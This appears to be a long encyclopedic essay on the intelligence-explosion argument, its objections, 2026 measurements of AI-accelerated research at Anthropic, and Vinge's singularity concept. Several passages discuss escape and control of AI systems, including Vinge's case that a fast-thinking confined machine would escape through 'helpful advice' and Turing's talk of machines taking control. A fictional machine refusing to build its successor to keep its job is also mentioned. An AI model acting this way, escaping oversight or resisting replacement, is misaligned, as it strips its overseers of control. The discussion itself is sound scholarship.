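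In Butler's account, people improve the machines. He notes that machines already help to make machines, but says that their reproduction will always stay in human hands. A few lines later he concedes that they may eventually develop reproductive organs. He does not imagine a machine that works out how to make a better one.

Alan Turing did not quite describe machines that redesign themselves either. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) described machines that would learn from experience. He expected that once they could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage they would take control, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had expanded his letter.

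### Good's definition, inference and proviso

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

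The famous version came six years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argues that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

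Later writers often drop the proviso. The History of Information website's entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends its quotation just before it. But the conclusion is false without the proviso, because people who had lost control of the machine would still need to make at least one more invention. The proviso is also circular. Good expects the machine to explain how to control it, so people would have to trust the machine before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

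Good answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Good (1962) had made the same reply, adding that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, in case several came into conflict. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man when there was an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could have ultraintelligence for twice the price. This estimate matters because it assumes that progress does not become unusually hard just above the human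 level, but Good gave no argument for it.

Good thought it more likely than not that people would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his design was a good guess. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn through positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language well. He estimated the machine's value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". The paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. In notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction".

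The inference has a gap because Good compares the machine with "any man", but no single person builds a computer. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the work of thousands of people using other people's tools and discoveries, and a machine could surpass each of them without surpassing all of them together. Good might reply that people could build many copies. That reply depends on how many they could build and at what cost, and someone proposed figures twenty years later.

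### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, laid out a series of milestones. At Milestone E, a machine solves problems about as well as one person in fields such as mathematics and computer science. At Milestone F, machines match the whole computer science community, and at Milestone G they exceed it many times over. Solomonoff then gave equations for the steps after E.

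Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

According to the first equation, money turns into researchers at the going price. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the price of computing every four years, as he thought the human one was doing. Combining the equations gives

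dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² term makes this growth hyperbolic, so c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. If R is 1, a year's spending at starting prices is enough to match the entire human community.

| R | Years to the "infinity point" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 |

(Solving the equation exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the infinity by only 17 years, because computing soon becomes cheap enough to make up for the cut.

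Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. If the price kept halving, they would cost 100 million by 2025. Spending ten million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1, which puts the infinity point around 2036. He took the infinity only as a sign that the equations break down, and instead expected at least hundredfold growth between 2025 and 2036. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, computers and the rest of the previous century's inventions in a single year.

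The second equation contains the most important assumption, that a community of fixed size will keep producing a doubling every four years, no matter how many it has already produced. Solomonoff saw the problem and admitted that for technologies "over the horizon" there was only faith based on past performance.

### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument without a price trend. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

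1. Before long there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of singularity writers. Every line of the argument is qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest.

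For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle imitate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise requires an extendible method, meaning one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Copying a brain into a computer is not extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

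The third premise contains Good's explosion. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are and therefore better at designing machines. It can design a better machine than people could, and so one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. The improvements must not dwindle to nothing, so Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence, which takes 49 generations if superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each generation adds 10%.

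He also shows that the argument works even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. It needs only one ability that machines can use to improve that same ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and whatever people care about. The link may be weak, in which case machines could become extraordinarily good at programming but remain poor at making peace.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and that "absent defeaters" excused anything that might get in the way. The published paper answers most of these complaints. It defines the terms, although one definition relies on a distance no one can measure, "as far as a person is beyond a mouse". It also avoids defining a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity,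 which would make the argument empty. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, Chalmers is wrong and cannot call that a defeater. But he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines, may choose not to continue.

### The ratio between one doubling and the next

Suppose the first doubling of a machine's ability takes 24 months and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. The doublings then take 24, 24q, 24q² months and so on. If q is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total of 24/(1 − q) months, which is 48 months for q = 1/2. If q is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

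Yudkowsky described the case of q = 1/2 in a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes. Computing speed doubles after two years of work. The machines doing the work now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, but the example shows what the argument needs. Here is how long seven doublings take, a 128-fold increase and so a little more than Chalmers's hundredfold:

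| q | Seven doublings | All further doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 years | 4 years in total |
| 0.9 | 10.4 years | 20 years in total |
| 1 | 14 years | No limit |
| 1.1 | 19 years | No limit |
| 2 | 254 years | No limit |

Whether q is above or below 1 determines whether the formula reaches infinity, but not whether machines become superintelligent within a lifetime. Values of 0.9 and 1.1 give opposite answers about infinity, yet their dates for the hundredfold machine differ by less than nine years. An argument that returns diminish slightly is therefore a good argument against a mathematical singularity but a weak one against superintelligence.

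Nobody expects q to stay constant either. Physical limits must eventually push it above 1. So the dispute is about how large q is at the start and how long it stays low. Most objections to Good's argument are reasons to think q is, or will soon be, well above 1.

### Harder ideas

Thorstad's main objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. His evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Moore's law looked like a steady trend only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

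This refutes the assumption in Solomonoff's second equation, but it does not by itself put q above 1. Let r be the number of times ability doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose machines do all the research, and twice the ability means twice the research per month. The next doubling of ability needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the machines work twice as fast. It therefore takes q = 2^(1/r)/2 times as long, which is below 1 whenever r is above 1.

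In the chip data, research effort grew by about 7% a year and density by about 35%, so r is about 5 and q would be about 0.57. Ideas became much harder to find, but chips improved even faster. Adding the same correction to Solomonoff's model delays his infinity point without removing it. But for the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply that r is about a third, which makes q about 4. The growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore rules out an explosion in the economy as a whole but not in chips. Thorstad's objection depends on the value of r for AI research, which the chip data don't provide, partly because a chip cannot build the factory that makes its successor.

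Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing power has produced roughly linear improvements in performance. This pattern depends largely on the choice of scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had already conceded that any such argument can fail if the measure is rescaled. For self-improvement, the relevant scale is how much faster the machine does AI research, which neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure.

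Diminishing returns can also take a harsher form, in which the improvements themselves shrink. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that makes possible a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, intelligence would rise by just 21% in total. He thought this was the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Turing helped to give the world the computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad finds this reply weak, and he is right. A single comparison from the beginning of a field is no evidence about the fiftieth generation of machines, and it is hard to say on what scale Turing was only slightly more able than other people.

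### Bottlenecks

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If machines do a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole process runs 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole would be only five times as fast. Thorstad thinks that self-improvement will face limits of this kind, and that machines that have improved at most tasks will be held back by the rest.

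Defenders answer that the slow share is not fixed, because people reorganise work around bottlenecks and machines that improve at everything eventually improve at the slow part too. This is a fair reply when the slow part is thinking, but less convincing when it is a physical experiment. In AI research, the most likely bottleneck is the supply of chips for testing ideas, because even a million brilliant researchers may not get far without them.

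Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, the measure Nordhaus used for capital and labour, between researchers and computing power. One specification gave 2.58, which means that extra researchers could easily make up for missing chips. Another, in which experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave about zero, which means that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips. Which estimate is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

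### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet's *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) argues that intelligence exists only in relation to a body, an environment and a set of problems, so it can't be increased in isolation. A human brain in an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. People with very high IQs mostly lead ordinary lives, because circumstances limit what anyone can do with their brain. Most human ability is stored outside the head, in language, books and tools. Chollet adds that no person has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves. Civilisation may do so, slowly, and a machine a little cleverer than one person would be just one more contributor to that work. This is the gap already noted in Good's argument, which compares the machine with "any man" rather than with civilisation as a whole.

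Yudkowsky replied the same year that chimpanzees live on the same planet as humans, and that the environment that supposedly limits intelligence did not stop humans from reaching the Moon. He argued that the gap between a highly intelligent person and an average one is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and a chimpanzee, so the ordinary lives of people with high IQs are little evidence of what a much larger difference would do. He answered Chollet's argument from the linear progress of science by saying that scientists' brains had stayed the same throughout, so the history of science doesn't show what happens when brains improve as well.

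That autumn Yudkowsky had also emphasised AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go after a few days of playing against itself. The example gives some support to both sides. AlphaGo Zero didn't need civilisation's books, but it had a perfect simulation of its environment that took little computation, because a game of Go is only its rules. AI research is an intermediate case, since it happens on computers and so suits a machine well, but each serious experiment takes time and expensive hardware. Chollet's point about environment is strongest as a version of the bottleneck objection. It doesn't address the chimpanzee example when used as a general argument that no machine could outdo the civilisation that built it.

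### Walsh's fast-thinking dog

The computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that machines may well become more intelligent than people, but in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) he doubts that this will lead to runaway self-improvement. Several of his arguments are about diminishing returns or ultimate limits, but three others are his own.

Faster thinking does not by itself make a mind more intelligent. A dog that thought a million times faster would still not play chess. Chalmers agrees that speed and intelligence are independent, and this argument weakens forecasts, like some of Kurzweil's, that infer intelligence from processor speed. It does not affect Good's argument, which starts with a machine that can already design machines before anyone speeds it up.

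Walsh also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at getting better at it. A translation program may improve with every text it reads without becoming better at learning. Defenders can accept the distinction, since Chalmers's version of the argument requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself. The question is then whether machines can do AI research, which people can test.

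Finally, Walsh argues that some problems grow exponentially harder with size. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer twice as fast can solve a problem only one unit larger in the same time, so even exponential improvement in machines brings slow progress. This limit applies to exact solutions in the worst case. People face the same limit and have achieved a lot with approximations, and a machine needs only better approximations than ours to surpass us. Walsh's argument is a reason to doubt that intelligence can grow without limit, but few careful writers predict that it will.

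### Estimates of the returns to AI research

The loop could close first in software, because a better algorithm doesn't need a new factory. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put r for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The formula above gives q values of about 2.8, 0.61 and 0.89, respectively. The range includes both progress that soon slows down and progress that keeps accelerating, and the central estimate is only just past the threshold for an explosion.

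With q at 0.89, a first doubling of 24 months leads to infinity in about 18 years. But Davidson and Houlden were considering a world in which machines already do all the research, where the first doubling might take far less time. If it took two months, the same q would lead to infinity in about 18 months. They thought such an explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into less than one, until software approached its limits.

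A dispute in 2026 was about how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In March, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, polled 130 research employees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress in this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed.

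In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI-safety research organisation Redwood Research doubted the fourfold gain. It also disagreed with Anthropic about how much faster researchers would have to work to double progress. Redwood thought about 5 times as fast would be enough, whereas Anthropic's statement implied about 40. Redwood's reading of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gave about 8.

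The value of q depends heavily on which figure is right. If progress varies as a fixed power of researchers' speed, that power is about 0.43 using Redwood's figure and about 0.19 using the figure of 40. If each doubling of a model's ability also doubles the speed of research labour, progress becomes 1.35 or 1.14 times as fast, respectively, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That makes q at best 0.74 or 0.88. A modest rise in difficulty would push q from 0.88 past 1, but a larger rise would be needed from 0.74.

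### The loop in late 2026

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. A model that writes three hundred lines where a person would have written a hundred raises the count without getting more done.

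Tests of research skills are more informative, because the goal stays the same from one model to the next. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still works correctly. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. It does show that the model had overtaken skilled people within a clearly defined experiment.

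Claude also did well on a more open problem, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

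Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 did better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that models' judgement is improving, but these win rates don't show that it had caught up with the researchers', because the 129 moments were picked for the researchers' mistakes.

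In September, Anthropic tried to measure the whole research process. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the first measure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from a month of internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous.

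"Led" means the model does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. This share can jump when many tasks cross that threshold at about the same time, so going from 1% to 26% in six months does not mean Claude became 26 times as useful. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the work that people and models do together. Claude also rated its own contribution, which is a reason to seek an outside assessment.

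METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

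The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. It rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts two explanations METR offered for that gap: the index may underrate Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune theirs more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

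Anthropic's own public account had been more cautious. Its August risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

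Some people suspected salesmanship, and *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June account. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its result makes it hard to dismiss the speed-up as marketing.

The claim that the speed-up shows a self-improvement loop is easier to question. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores had already begun rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI did very little AI research. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason step by step. So progress can nearly double in pace without much self-improvement, and METR itself thought factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

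Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed another of METR's conclusions, that it had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says this conclusion covers the next year and points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's conclusion is the most direct evidence so far against the view that q is already far above 1, but it does not measure q. Measuring q would require showing how much extra speed each equal gain in ability brings while staff and computing power stay the same, and at Anthropic all three were growing at once.

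People still chose which problems to work on, decided which results to trust, and recognised dead ends. They also reviewed code, and Anthropic found that this review had become a bottleneck once models were writing so much of the code, as Amdahl's law would predict. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test from November 2026 in which Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

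## The claim that nobody can see past the singularity

Vinge held that if machines came to design better machines and ended up far more intelligent than people, nobody could see what would happen next. He reached this view through his other profession, writing fiction, where an author cannot give a character thoughts that the author is unable to think.

### A story nobody could write

Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", published in *Analog* in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose brain scientists have linked to a computer. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first person to get the same treatment. He later recalled that he once tried something similar, and that the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, began the rejection letter with "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In "True Names" (1981), Vinge partly avoided the problem by having the story's artificial mind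 run on inadequate hardware, so that it thinks very slowly.

Vinge's *Omni* article of January 1983 turned the difficulty into a claim about the future itself. He wrote that the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, "so that the world remains intelligible".

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) leaves out the event itself. A few people wake from suspended animation fifty million years in the future and find that everyone else has vanished. Each survivor has a theory, such as war, ecological collapse or aliens, but Vinge never confirms what happened. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, calls the novel the first work of science fiction explicitly devoted to the singularity, and quotes a speech in which one character extrapolates from the last records. By 2200,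 the character says, people could raise human intelligence itself, and by about 2250 they could probably achieve any goal that they could state objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals, "but not what we could understand". The character thus makes a very bold forecast and then almost immediately says that forecasting has become impossible, a tension also present in Vinge's non-fiction.

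In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of physics so that great intelligence is possible only in the outer parts of the galaxy, which let him write about characters of ordinary ability elsewhere. The novel still includes superhuman "Powers", and Yudkowsky complained in a 1996 mailing-list post that Vinge could no more write a realistic Power than an amoeba could write a realistic human. Yudkowsky then wrote that a real Power would not have been taken by surprise and would have worked out where the weapon against its enemy was hidden. These predictions weaken his comparison, because an amoeba could not make any about a human.

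### The 1993 essay

Vinge set out the idea in full in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. His essay for it, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake", or a large network might wake up together with its users. A person might become so closely linked to a computer that the person counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

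Vinge's four routes are not independent, although he took their number as a reason for confidence that one of them would work. He said that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in a comment added to the 2013 reprint, *Technological Singularity*, he said that the biological route does too. If hardware had stalled, all four might have stalled.

He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, since people already have minds that work. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and thought the internet might lead to the singularity before any other approach did.

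Vinge compared people with animals to support his claims that the change would be fast and strange. Animals solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions through the survival or death of creatures. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine running such simulations much faster still would begin a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. The analogy rests on a single case, and although it makes a large change plausible, it does not show that people would understand nothing about what followed.

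Vinge acknowledged that the singularity might never happen. Machines may be unable to think, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued, or a single neuron may do far more computing than most researchers believed, so that the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. But he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that passing a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but Vinge extended it to a world in which every government is terrified of the result. The argument is weaker there, because terrified rivals have a strong reason to agree on inspections.

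He did not expect anyone to keep such a machine locked up either. He compared it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and so has nearly two years of thinking time for each of their minutes. Sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also led to escape. He did not trust built-in rules of behaviour, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able, and competition would favour machines without them.

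Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers were the first to encounter the problem, as "an opaque wall across the future". He nevertheless said a good deal about the world after the singularity. Superhuman minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. Minds of human ability might survive as components of larger ones, with some used only to process signals. Humanity might die out. He thought that even a benign version of this world would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate and lasting selves.

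### Knowing who will win

The claim that nobody can see past the singularity has two versions. The strong one is that nothing can be said about what follows, and the weak one is that nobody can predict the specific things a superhuman mind will do.

Chess shows the difference between the weak and strong versions of the claim. When a club player rated 1,600 meets a champion rated 2,800, the rating formula puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 in the champion's favor. As with Deep Blue, the club player cannot reliably predict the champion's moves but can be almost certain of the result, and the gap in ability explains both. The weak version is therefore true of chess, and the strong version is false. Even the weak version needs the word "reliably", because some moves are forced and a beginner can predict them.

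A novelist has to write a superhuman character's dialogue, motives and plans, so knowing only that the character wins is not enough. A forecaster may need only the outcome. Vinge's experience as a writer is therefore good evidence for the weak version of the claim but hardly any for the strong one. His prisoner example also counts against the strong version, because Vinge was confident that the prisoner would get out without knowing what the helpful advice would be.

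The weak version of the claim is also true of much of ordinary history. In July 1998, a mailing-list poster remarked that people in 1798 could not have predicted the world of 1898, and people in 1898 could not have predicted the world of 1998. If Vinge meant only this, the singularity would be no different from those earlier centuries, so his claim requires it to differ from them in kind.

Chess is an easy case, though, because the club player knows the rules and knows that the champion wants to win. Most of Vinge's critics went on to argue about whether anyone can know the equivalent about a superhuman mind.

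### The 1998 symposium

Some of Vinge's readers held the strong version more firmly than he did. In July 1998, a member of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, wrote that they could not see how anyone who goes "on two legs" could sensibly speculate about what would follow the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson replied by asking what would count as sensible speculation.

That summer Hanson invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, allowing each of them 1,500 words, according to *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. Thirteen contributed, though Good, who was invited, did not. Vinge answered them all, and two weeks of open argument followed on the mailing list in September. The 2013 reprint, by Brin, Broderick and colleagues, names eight authors. In earlier conversations Vinge had mostly met people who doubted that machines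 could reach even the human level, but this group complained most often about the claim that nobody can know what lies past the singularity.

#### Rules that still apply

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, considered a future predictable to some extent, even without certainty, if there are grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others, as there were before the American presidential election of 1996. On that definition, the strong version of the claim implies that no outcome is more likely than another, which Nielsen thought ridiculous.

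His main example was physical law. Relativity makes it very unlikely that any machine will send signals faster than light. Quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies an unknown quantum state, which physicists proved in 1982 using only principles known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future technology long before anyone builds it. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer.

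Vinge recalled having said, or having let a character say, that any goal people could state and measure would be attainable after the singularity. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would not be. But Nielsen granted that limits like these are arguably not the interesting ones. They are like knowing that a bishop never leaves its colour, which rules out some positions but reveals little about how the game will go. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about politics or economic life after the singularity.

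#### What the machines would want

Bostrom thought people could also know a superintelligence's aims, because people would supply them. He expected it to have its makers' values unless somebody made a serious mistake, and to have the power to reshape the world to suit them. He proposed predicting the long run by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first such machine is built, and asking what world would best satisfy each of them. He called this the "track hypothesis". He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

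The weakest part of this argument is the exception for serious mistakes. If builders often fail to give a machine the values they intend, one can predict very little from the builders' values. Bostrom also admitted that people might know which goals would shape a future without being able to work out what it would contain or imagine living in it. They might be as baffled as goldfish in that sense and still be able to predict a lot.

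#### The goldfish

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that this comparison assumes no mind can understand a much more intelligent one. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they lack abstract thought. People have abstract thought, language and several sciences of the mind, so someone could explain to them the general nature of a greater mind. Hanson thought the future would become gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looked, as usual, with no point beyond which prediction was impossible.

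Damien Sullivan, another contributor, went further and argued that a person with enough time and data could understand anything a superhuman could, because the two would differ only as a small computer differs from a large one. But this argument sets no limit on the time needed, and an explanation that takes a million years to read is useless to anyone who has to act on it.

On the mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney distinguished understanding from prediction. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it correctly predicts danger when it flies away from large animals, since some people do catch butterflies. Lice also live quite successfully on people without understanding them. Finney expected that people could likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about minds far beyond their understanding.

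Vinge had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he said that a more level-headed view had come to seem increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person. It would be supported by an enormously better system of unconscious processing, and would seem to us like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge was prepared to defend a "mild form" of the claim, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

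Hanson found it hard to object to that, and concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although he still liked the word. By the end of the two weeks, Hanson had given up trying to define the concept. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans. Vinge kept to this milder claim afterwards. When Hanson later wrote an essay on the economics of the singularity, Vinge praised it for avoiding most of the weirdness, but added that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into its later part.

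#### How fast the view would close

Other contributors disputed that the change would be sudden. If it is slow, people can adjust their forecasts as it happens. The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of companies and people who work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before economists saw much effect on productivity. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point mathematically, saying that a simple "resistive term" removes any singularity. Vinge, who had never meant a literal infinity, replied that superhumans would probably soon have an infrastructure of their own.

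The novelist David Brin offered three possible futures: a singularity of some kind, self-destruction, or a retreat into a more traditional society that discourages risky exploration. Vinge liked this approach because he saw the singularity as one scenario among several, and he used More's comments to sketch another in which it never comes. In that scenario, software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, so each tenfold gain in computing power adds the same small improvement, and every attempt to build a very large system fails. Vinge proposed watching how programmers worked. He would bet on stagnation if they kept to deterministic engineering, but the singularity was probably coming if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods and the most powerful systems came to resemble animals more than machines. Developers now train their strongest systems instead of writing out the rules,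 and often cannot say in advance what a system will do, so the sign he described has largely appeared. Vinge doubted that people could see far ahead, and this forecast, though good, covered only the period before a singularity.

### Paradise and ruin

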